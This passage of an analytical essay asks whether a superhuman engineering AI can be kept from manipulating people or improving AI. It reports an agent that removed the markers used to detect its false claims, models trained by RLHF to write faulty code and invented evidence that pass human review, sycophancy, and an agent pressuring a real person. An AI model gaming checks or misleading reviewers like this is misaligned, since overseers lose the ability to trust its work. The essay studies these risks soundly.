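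Programming and hacking have a lot in common, so this is the pattern we would hope to see if the attempt had worked, but other changes in training could have produced it too. To measure the attempt's effect, someone would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way but without the attempt. Any reduction also did little to limit the next model. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, with its safeguards off, was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests, though still far behind Mythos Preview.

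### From facts to skills

Cyber ability is a skill, whereas most of the research concerns facts. Facts about dangerous viruses are relatively easy to filter out of training data because they are precise and appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast such facts with tendencies, such as a tendency to write abusive text. When other researchers filtered out abusive and harmful text, some of the resulting models were easier to trick into misbehaving. The researchers suggested that a model sometimes has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is true of tendencies but not of precise scientific knowledge.

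Manipulation takes skill as well as a tendency to use it, but the skill doesn't depend on rare information. Novels, letters, product reviews and court reports all show people influencing each other, so a filter that removed every example would leave very little human writing. A developer could remove only the most explicit material, such as manuals for salesmen and interrogators, but the model would still learn a great deal about manipulation from the rest. An AI that had learned nothing about manipulation might also fail to notice when its own explanations were misleading a client.

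Some of the experiments removed skills, including a broad one (speaking Spanish) and a procedure (long division). A classifier can easily recognise Spanish by its words and division by its symbols, but manipulative text is much harder to label, for the same reason that manipulative requests are hard to detect. Confinement can work even when some labels are missing, but it still needs some reliable ones to start with.

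Text about AI research is easier to recognise, so a developer could filter out papers on training methods and the code that implements them. But Rathi and Radford warn that a classifier trained to find text about a subject may miss other text that builds the same ability. A model that had never read a paper on neural networks would still learn programming, statistics and how to run an experiment.

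None of these teams tried to remove skill at manipulation or AI research. Rathi and Radford say developers might want a model to be bad at running disinformation campaigns, and Cloud and colleagues mention the capacity for deception. But they tested their methods on medicine and on stories about trees, which are much easier to label.

The results are therefore most useful to someone building a specialised system. An AI that designs airframes can do without whole subjects, and its makers need only recognise those subjects to leave them out. The results are less useful for a general assistant that has to hold a conversation without being able to manipulate. They are also less useful for an AI that plans transit, because it could pick up the missing knowledge while working, as the models in *Deep Ignorance* did when they were given the right passage.

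### Why inability is hard to prove

Suppose a developer has used all these methods and the system now fails every test of manipulation. This shows that the testers did not find a way to make it succeed. To be unable to manipulate, it would have to fail whatever anyone tried:

*best result in the tests so far ≤ best result anyone could get*

More tests can raise the number on the left, but they can't limit the one on the right. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this of their own results and expect that other forms of tampering could draw more capability out of their models.

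Retraining a model provides better evidence than only asking it questions, because a hidden skill comes back quickly, while a model that lacks the skill has to learn it from the beginning. Several researchers cited by O'Brien and colleagues argue that resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that a model really lacks a dangerous ability. The Korean experiment suggests the standard that a model has lost its Korean if it learns the language no faster than a model that never knew any.

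To apply this standard to manipulation, testers would need a comparison model that was fluent in a human language but trained without any text about people influencing each other. It is hard to imagine what text they could use. They might be able to apply the standard to an airframe simulator with no language, but it would have little ability to manipulate that they could test.

The result also depends on the quality of the test. On the original biological weapons questions, always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Even so, one form of tampering made their filtered models look knowledgeable when they could compare the four answers, but not when they had to judge each answer separately.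 The researchers think the models had learned tricks for multiple-choice questions. Tests of manipulation are harder to design, as Anthropic's inconclusive result suggests.

A claim of inability also has to specify how much further training it allows for, since a network can relearn a missing subject with enough training. The 305 million tokens of retraining in *Deep Ignorance* are less than a thousandth of the models' original training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much, and that anyone who could do it could probably do more. They expect good data to be the real obstacle, because their questions and texts about biological weapons cost more than $200,000 to produce.

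Manipulation has no such protection, because advertisements, sales scripts and fraudulent emails are plentiful and easy to obtain. At most, a developer could reasonably claim that a system would remain a poor manipulator without a certain amount of further training. If the system were also good at AI research, it might be able to do that training itself.

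## Whether engineering can be separated from improving AI

An AI that retrained itself to manipulate people would need to know how to train AI. Designing airframes requires none of that knowledge, but designing software requires a good deal of it. Whether engineering can be separated from self-improvement also depends on whether self-improvement means an AI changing itself, building a successor or speeding up human research.

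### Changing itself

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help it reach its goals. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody found a feasible way to build one until capable language models arrived. It is easy to try a useful change to complicated software but very hard to prove that the change will help.

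*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a practical version that tests changes instead of proving that they help. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus a program that gives it tools, shows it files and controls when it retries. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and has it edit its own program. It then tests the edited agent on programming problems and keeps it if it does well enough. The archive keeps many different agents, so a later one can build on an idea that did not help at first. The paper reports that the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a test made from real faults in published software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

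The language model's parameters stayed frozen, so the agents could only find better ways to use the model, for instance by giving it better editing tools. They also could not change the procedure that chose which agents to develop further. Later systems have loosened this second limit. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure for making changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rebuilds its tools while working on a task.

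All of this is ordinary programming applied to an unusual program. A superhuman programmer would therefore be able to change itself in this way, and its makers could not remove that ability, only deny it access to its own files. An AI that designs airframes and produces only shapes and materials could lack the ability, as could an AI that designs chips and knows circuits but cannot write general software.

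### Building a successor

Building a better AI from scratch takes more than programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering, which includes writing code and running training, and research, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting the results. A superhuman programmer would have the engineering skills almost by definition, but might still be poor at research.

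Current models show that engineering overlaps with improving AI, but that the two are not the same. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against expecting anything similar from a real training run. But the comparison with earlier models and with people is fair, and the test measures a skill that AI developers use constantly.

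*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the other half of the work, open-ended research. It took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computers for its experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference. They gave the two papers scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

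The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small datasets they had built by hand or generated artificially, and they presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and left the research unchanged. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways.

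Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew they were grading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the faults were basic enough that these biases probably don't explain the verdicts. In mid-2026, then, a system could be excellent at engineering AI software but poor at AI research.

Nobody designed this weakness, however, and developers are trying to remove it. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive direction, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. Both scores are inflated because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had done badly,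 so the improvement between models is more informative than either score. At 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

A developer could try to preserve the gap by not training a programming model in research judgement. But this would only stop the model from building a successor alone, because a person with good judgement could supply what it lacked.

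### Speeding up the people who build AI

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people working with their tools are the natural route to recursive improvement. AI development consists of many tasks, such as preparing data, designing networks, writing training code and comparing results. Developers can automate these tasks one at a time, and progress speeds up because each new tool makes the next one quicker to build. No tool has to modify itself, have goals outside its task, or have information about the other tools, because the improvement takes place in the research operation as a whole.

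Drexler found this encouraging. If automated research can produce rapid progress without a self-modifying agent, people can still decide which systems to develop. But the same argument is a problem for anyone who wants an engineer that is poor at improving AI. A ban on self-modification would have stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine but left developers free to automate everything else.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, shows how this works. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system with two main parts. One is a language model that modifies some of the better programs found so far. The other is an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, that scores the results. Over many rounds, the programs improve at whatever the evaluator measures.

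*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists scheduling work in data centres, designing circuits and multiplying matrices (the large tables of numbers used in AI training) among its applications. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made important matrix-multiplication code used to train its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also found a better scheduling rule, which recovered about 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and a simplified arithmetic circuit that went into the design of one of Google's AI chips.

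These savings are small, but Gemini models also generate AlphaEvolve's proposals. A Gemini model therefore helped reduce the training time of later Gemini models without changing its own parameters or inventing a new kind of model. People chose the goal of reducing training time and set up the evaluator that scored the model's work, which the model could not change. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out how to express what they wanted, because hidden requirements often became clear only after the first results.

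AlphaEvolve speeds up AI training in the same way that it speeds up any other calculation. A simulator of hypersonic airflow, like AI training, may spend much of its running time multiplying matrices. A developer cannot have an excellent general code optimiser that is unable to optimise AI code, because AI code differs from other code mainly in who uses the result.

The chip designer could likewise know nothing about training data, network design or experimental method, and so be unable to build a successor, but its chips would still help people build one. A developer can refuse requests for such chips, as Anthropic does with customers of Fable 5, but it can make the system unable to contribute only by making it bad at designing training chips.

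### How much faster AI research has become

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of how much AI now contributes to AI research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

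Anthropic estimated from Slack messages and other internal records that Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026, and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. "Led" therefore describes how Anthropic divides a task between Claude and a supervisor. The 26 per cent figure does not measure how much of the research Claude chose or how fast the research went.

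Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports from Anthropic's stock market filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of code contributions in September 2026. From July to September, engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day, on average, as in 2024. This does not mean that AI progress is 45 times as fast, because more code is not necessarily better code, and writing code is only part of the work.

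Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and a new tool does 40 weeks of the work ten times as fast. Those 40 weeks shrink to four, but the other 60 remain, so the project takes 64 weeks and the whole goes about 1.56 times as fast. In general, if a tool speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*:

*overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

With *p* at 0.4 and *s* at 10, this is 1/(0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56. An infinitely fast tool would raise it only to 1/0.6, or about 1.67. To double the overall pace, a tenfold tool has to cover about 56 per cent of the work. If it covers 90 per cent, the project goes more than five times as fast. The last few tasks to resist automation therefore limit the overall pace a great deal, and any progress in automating them would have a large effect.

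Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic saw one of its effects when Claude began producing code faster than people could review it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a company study in which AI agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI also rose, from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring.

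The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they may run more experiments because each one takes less work, or take on jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic says Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one kind of error in April 2026, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Such work has some value, but probably much less than four years of the company's most important research.

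For most of 2026, AI seemed to speed up research overall by less than a factor of two. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its progress when it assessed Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report likewise described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already objected that an earlier Anthropic report neglected the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

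METR's later study of Anthropic gives a higher figure. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and had access to unreleased results, computing records and staff. Using Anthropic's index of test results, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty.

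The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. To protect confidential information, Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual. Allowing for such problems, METR's wider range was 1.3 to 3 times.

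Even the low end is a noticeable acceleration, and METR found that Anthropic's researchers were getting it mainly by using the models as assistants. An AI can contribute a lot to AI progress without being able to replace a research team. A superhuman programmer could contribute more, even with no scientific judgement.

### Whether the gains run out

Self-improvement would be less alarming if each gain made the next one harder. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that we should expect this. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining the regular doubling of components on a computer chip took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that progress can stall at whichever input is scarcest, and that physical resources set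 limits. Large increases in computing power have also tended to bring much smaller gains in performance. Chess programs' ratings have risen roughly in a straight line while their computing power has grown exponentially.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this dispute into something people could measure. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In a simplified model, this requires:

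*return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1*

Each term measures how strongly one quantity responds to another, in percentage terms. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of training algorithms and the resources that go into research have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they use Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and on its scale the effect is about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that an AI scoring one point higher on the index must raise total research effort by at least 15 per cent.

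Cunningham and colleagues compare this with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. Staff surveyed in 2026 thought AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point, which is well below 15 per cent even though the staff probably overestimated their productivity.

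The result depends heavily on some uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that training algorithms improve tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. Substituting only that figure roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so AI would be above it according to the same survey. The effect per point is also probably rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

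Another reply to Thorstad is that researchers and computing power do not have to stay fixed. A more capable model earns more money, which its developer can spend on chips, data and staff. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats these as separate feedback loops that could help sustain an acceleration that better algorithms alone could not. These loops can also run into limits, such as shortages of electricity or investors, and they usually work more slowly than changes to software.

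Even if Thorstad is right, a system that can design one better successor is not as weak at self-improvement as its makers wanted. But if the gains shrink quickly, as he argues, failing to separate engineering from self-improvement would do less harm, and people would have more time to notice the failure.

### Improving only what can be measured

A different argument is called the "Goodhart singularity", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. Automated research works best where a computer can score the results, so it may produce AI that gets rapidly better at tests and at optimising code but improves slowly at everything that is hard to measure, including the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking.

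Cunningham and colleagues think something like this is quite likely. They expect narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, to accelerate before broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Such an acceleration might also end quickly. If code already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient on that chip. Likewise, if two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one, the total cost can't fall by more than half.

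An AI can also raise a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Researchers once asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools. One resulting agent removed the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims. In a less blatant case, Anthropic had Claude agents work on how a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, compared with about 23 per cent for two human researchers, but their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

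Anthropic replies that AI progress rarely depends on brilliant insights. Researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. Anthropic also says that "research taste" may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system trying only to raise a score might find something with broad effects. If it found a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, models might soon improve in areas where data are scarce.

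The Goodhart argument is also less comforting for an engineering AI than for AI in general. As in Knight Lee's argument about feedback, skill at engineering and skill at optimising AI code should improve together because both are easy to check, while research judgement falls behind. A developer could then get a superhuman engineer that could not direct an AI laboratory but would still be extremely useful to the people who do.

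### What engineering remains

A developer who wanted to leave out AI development and everything that feeds into it would first have to exclude general programming, because the same skill produces training code. The developer would also have to exclude training chips, the machines that manufacture them, and probably the compilers that turn programs into instructions for them. Some mathematics would have to be excluded too, since a faster way of multiplying matrices helps AI as much as it helps aircraft simulation.

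In other cases, whether engineering speeds up AI depends on what AI developers are short of. Anthropic lists the expansion of electricity grids among the things that might limit AI progress. If it does, a system that designs cheaper power stations or better cooling for data centres could speed up AI even if it contained no information about neural networks. Clean energy, which Suleyman named among the uses of a limited superintelligence, is therefore not completely separate from AI development.

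Profits from any kind of engineering could fund AI development. A company that grew rich from hypersonic aircraft, for example, could spend the money on chips or an AI laboratory. But people would make that decision, and a rule that excluded every such possibility would exclude all engineering. A more workable rule would exclude designs used mainly to develop or run AI, and skills that transfer directly to that work.

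This would still allow work on aircraft, ships, bridges, water systems, medical devices, and most drugs and materials. It could even allow some software, such as flight-control programs written in a language too restricted to train a neural network. Power stations would probably be allowed, unless their designer was working mainly for data centres.

The developer would give up a lot by excluding general programming, because engineering AI has advanced furthest there. But the remaining fields include much of what people have traditionally meant by engineering, and a system could be superhuman in them without being useful as an AI researcher. Planning city transit also wouldn't improve AI, although it requires some understanding of passengers.

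## Whether engineering can be separated from manipulating people

An AI transit planner that can forecast how many passengers a slower bus will lose has only part of what it would need to manipulate a councillor. A manipulator has to know how people generally respond to things like flattery or a deadline, and knowing the particular person helps. It also needs skill with language, a plan for what to say and when, and a way to reach its target. A system that lacks one or two of these may be a poor manipulator, so a developer may not have to remove them all.

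The three design tasks differ in how many of these components they require.

| Component | Hypersonic airframe | City transit network | Training chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of people in general | How much heat and acceleration a crew can stand | How passengers choose routes and react to fares and delays | None |
| Knowledge of particular people | None | Little at first, more as officials object to drafts | None |
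| Skill with language | Enough to agree a specification and explain the result | The same, and enough to read complaints | Enough to agree a specification and explain the result |
| A plan | A search through shapes and materials | A building programme that may depend on votes and budgets | A search through circuit layouts |
| A channel | The design and its test results | The design, the published case for it and public consultations | The design and its test results |

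Every useful engineering system has a way to communicate with people, because somebody has to read its designs. It also has some ability to plan, as Yudkowsky argues, but it can plan around people only if it can predict what they will do. For systems that design airframes or chips, whether engineering can be separated from manipulation therefore depends mainly on the system's command of language and knowledge of people. Drexler's arrangement confines most of that language and knowledge to the program that talks to the client. A system that plans transit, however, needs some knowledge of people to do its job and learns more about them as it works.

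### What makes language models persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, that measured how much some of these components contribute to persuasion. Each participant had a text conversation with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and a typical one moved opinion by about 9 points.

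The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the conversations more persuasive.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | +3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (open models) | +2.3 |
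| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not statistically significant |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a simple instruction to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 |

The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least a dozen possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024.

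Knowing about the participant helped the models surprisingly little, but they had only the person's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, facts such as age and political party. An engineering system could learn far more about a client over months of meetings.

The amount of information in a conversation mattered much more. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between all experimental conditions, and 75 per cent among models post-trained by their developers. Some methods from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than telling the model to be persuasive.

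### Against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it a further 4.6 points. AI also beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. None of the 275 debaters and members of the public with individual estimates did better than the AI average.

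AI seems to persuade people better than human debaters do mainly because it can supply so much information so quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

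In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

These results came from paid volunteers typing to strangers about politics. They also provide little evidence about planning, because a fifteen-minute conversation is too short for a long campaign. An AI that deals with the same officials for years might do better or worse than these figures indicate.

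### What this means for an engineering system

A developer can leave out some of the training that makes a model persuasive, because an engineering system doesn't need to learn which replies change people's minds. That training requires thousands of conversations with measured results, which are scarcer than ordinary sales scripts. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work, worries that others could use the rest to train persuasive models.

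But a model can still be persuasive without this training, as Llama 3.1 8B was when it moved opinion by about 6 points. A developer might also make a model more persuasive by accident. OpenAI's later training accounted for the largest gain in the table, and outsiders don't know which part of it was responsible.

The ability to make dense factual arguments is harder to withhold from an engineering AI, because the AI has to explain its designs. A good report on a wing covers loads, temperatures, safety margins and costs, and the AI knows all of these better than its client does. If people are persuaded mainly by facts, a knowledgeable AI that writes clearly will be persuasive without any special training.

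An engineering AI will also have a more attentive audience than a political chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main practical limit on political persuasion by AI may be that few people would choose to have long, demanding conversations about policy. Someone who has commissioned an aircraft, by contrast, has a good reason to read about it.

Some evidence suggests that facts are better at changing opinions than at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions and give money to the organisations behind them. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Supplying information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It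 still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others.

A system that relies on facts might therefore convince a safety board that a design is sound but be less able to rush the board into a vote. Some facts, however, also persuade people to act. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 described what a donation to Save the Children would achieve to participants, who then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give. The model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. An engineering system uses much the same kind of fact when it explains how many lives a safer junction would save.

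Developers could also slow the system down, as in the experiment that limited AI to human speed. If it discussed designs in short messages and put the figures in a table for clients to check in their own time, it would lose some of its persuasive advantage, but it might still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

### Persuasion without manipulation

All these experiments measured persuasion. They recorded how far people moved, without establishing whether the model had informed their judgement or got around it.

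Participants were poor at telling accurate information from inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments, instructing GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate to 62 per cent, from 78 per cent under other instructions. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of its information was false.

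However, lying did not seem to help. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A persuader apparently gains from making many claims, true or false, and most listeners can't tell which are true. An engineer reviewing an airframe can rerun the simulation, but a councillor reading forty claims about passenger numbers usually has to take someone's word for them.

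Google DeepMind has tried to measure manipulation separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. About a third of the participants read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to the model when it had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive them. The rest talked to the model when it was instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt.

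In the policy conversations, an AI judge found these techniques in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to use them, and in 8.8 per cent from the model that merely had a goal. Yet the additional manipulation often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt even went with less change of mind, while disparaging other groups went with more. (These last results are exploratory correlations, so the techniques may not have caused the difference.)

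The study doesn't show how many people the model manipulated successfully, because it counted every change in the intended direction. But it suggests that a system would be nearly as influential if its developer removed the crude techniques. It also suggests that giving a model a goal in a conversation is enough to produce some manipulation. That supports Drexler's preference for advisers that are rewarded for estimating consequences accurately, whatever the client decides.

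### Learning what passes inspection

An engineering system might mislead its reviewers without any knowledge of psychology. If developers reward it for designs that reviewers approve, it may learn which faults reviewers miss.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on a scoring model trained to predict people's ratings. The researchers had too few ratings of programs to train one, so they imitated how people check programs. Because students in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests for each program, the researchers rewarded a model with 7 billion parameters whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, out of 34 on average.

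After this training, the model's programs were hardly more likely to be correct, but they looked better to the people checking them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The share of programs they approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, and the share of wrong programs they approved rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. They made more mistakes even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

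After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so the students depended more on testing. In one example, the students' tests caught the original model's wrong program, which passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests, but missed the newly trained model's, which passed only 26.8 per cent.

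A second experiment, on questions about long passages of text, produced a similar result. The model learned to defend wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. With one source of human ratings, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent.

The programming experiment is more relevant to a restricted engineer, because nobody judged the programs during that training or taught the model about its reviewers. The reward still reproduced the reviewers' habits. This weakens the case for an independent audit by people the designer knows nothing about, since a reward can contain information about the auditors even if the training text does not. An AI transit planner rewarded for winning approval might learn to put its weakest forecasts in a long appendix without having any concept that officials get tired.

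Wen and colleagues used models that are now very old and gave their reviewers little time, but later commercial models have shown a related fault. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. It also describes earlier evidence that people tend to prefer answers that match their beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes makes models less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how biases in these preferences distort the reward and then the model's behaviour. These cases support only part of what Wen and colleagues found, because flattery is easier to notice than a wrong program that passes inspection.

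### Rewards from simulators and physical tests

Wen and colleagues also trained the programming model again, rewarding it only when a program passed all the tests for its problem. It then wrote correct programs more often, and reviewers' mistaken approvals increased much less than under the two-test reward. The reviewers' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program worked.

Both rewards were automatic, so replacing human assessors with a computer is not enough. The computer has to check whether the design works, rather than imitate a hurried human inspection. An AI designer trained on a simulator's calculations of an aircraft's skin temperature learns almost nothing about the people who will read those calculations.

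However, an AI trained in a simulator may learn about the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator underestimates heating behind a sharp edge, training will favour sharp edges, and the engineers will receive a bad design with excellent simulated results. Similarly, the empty placeholders in the translation of Bun hid errors from the compiler.

Physical tests help because they don't share the simulator's errors. A wind tunnel can expose an overheated edge, and engineers can measure a sample chip's speed and power use. These tests are slow and expensive, so developers will probably train mostly in simulation and check the results with physical tests.

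Simulators and physical tests answer fewer questions about the design of a transit network, so people's opinions of it matter more. The developers could let officials choose among finished designs without using those choices to reward the AI planner. The planner would then learn less about what officials approve of, but it would also take longer to learn what the city wants.

### A case from a general model

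In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent working on a technical task had put pressure on a real person. This shows that a technical assignment doesn't always keep a general model from trying to influence people. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, or whether the model's technical skill had anything to do with it.

The case is even weaker evidence about a restricted system. A general language model can draw on fluent language and wide knowledge of people in every task, even those that need neither. A generator that produces only wing shapes could not apply that kind of pressure. The case is a more useful warning about a transit planner that can write to officials, because the planner would have most of the same components. To find out what it would do, researchers would have to test it with an official blocking its plan.

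### Harm that needs no manipulation

Even if engineering could be completely separated from manipulation, the resulting AI would still be dangerous. An airframe that carries passengers at six times the speed of sound could be adapted to carry a warhead. A superhuman programmer could find flaws in the software that runs a power station, and exploiting them might not require deceiving anyone. A design can also kill people because its specification left something out.

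The system's lack of knowledge about people also would not restrain its owners. A government could use it to design better missiles even if it could not manipulate anyone.

Manipulative people could still use an AI that is strong at engineering but weak at manipulation, because they can supply what it lacks. A fraudster may already understand his victims and have a plan and a list of phone numbers. He might want the AI only to build tools, such as software that disguises his voice or sends ten thousand messages an hour.

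Software also raises Hubinger's worry about STEM AI, that a restricted system could build an unrestricted one. If its user provided the data and the models, an AI with superhuman programming skill could build something like the system that chose replies in the 2025 experiments, even if it could not write a persuasive sentence itself. An AI that designs airframes and produces only shapes and materials could not build such a system.

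A developer could train an AI programmer to refuse requests for software that manipulates people. But a program that selects the most effective message looks much the same whether it is used to remind patients to take their medicine or to trick pensioners into giving up their savings, and an AI that knew very little about people would struggle to tell these uses apart.
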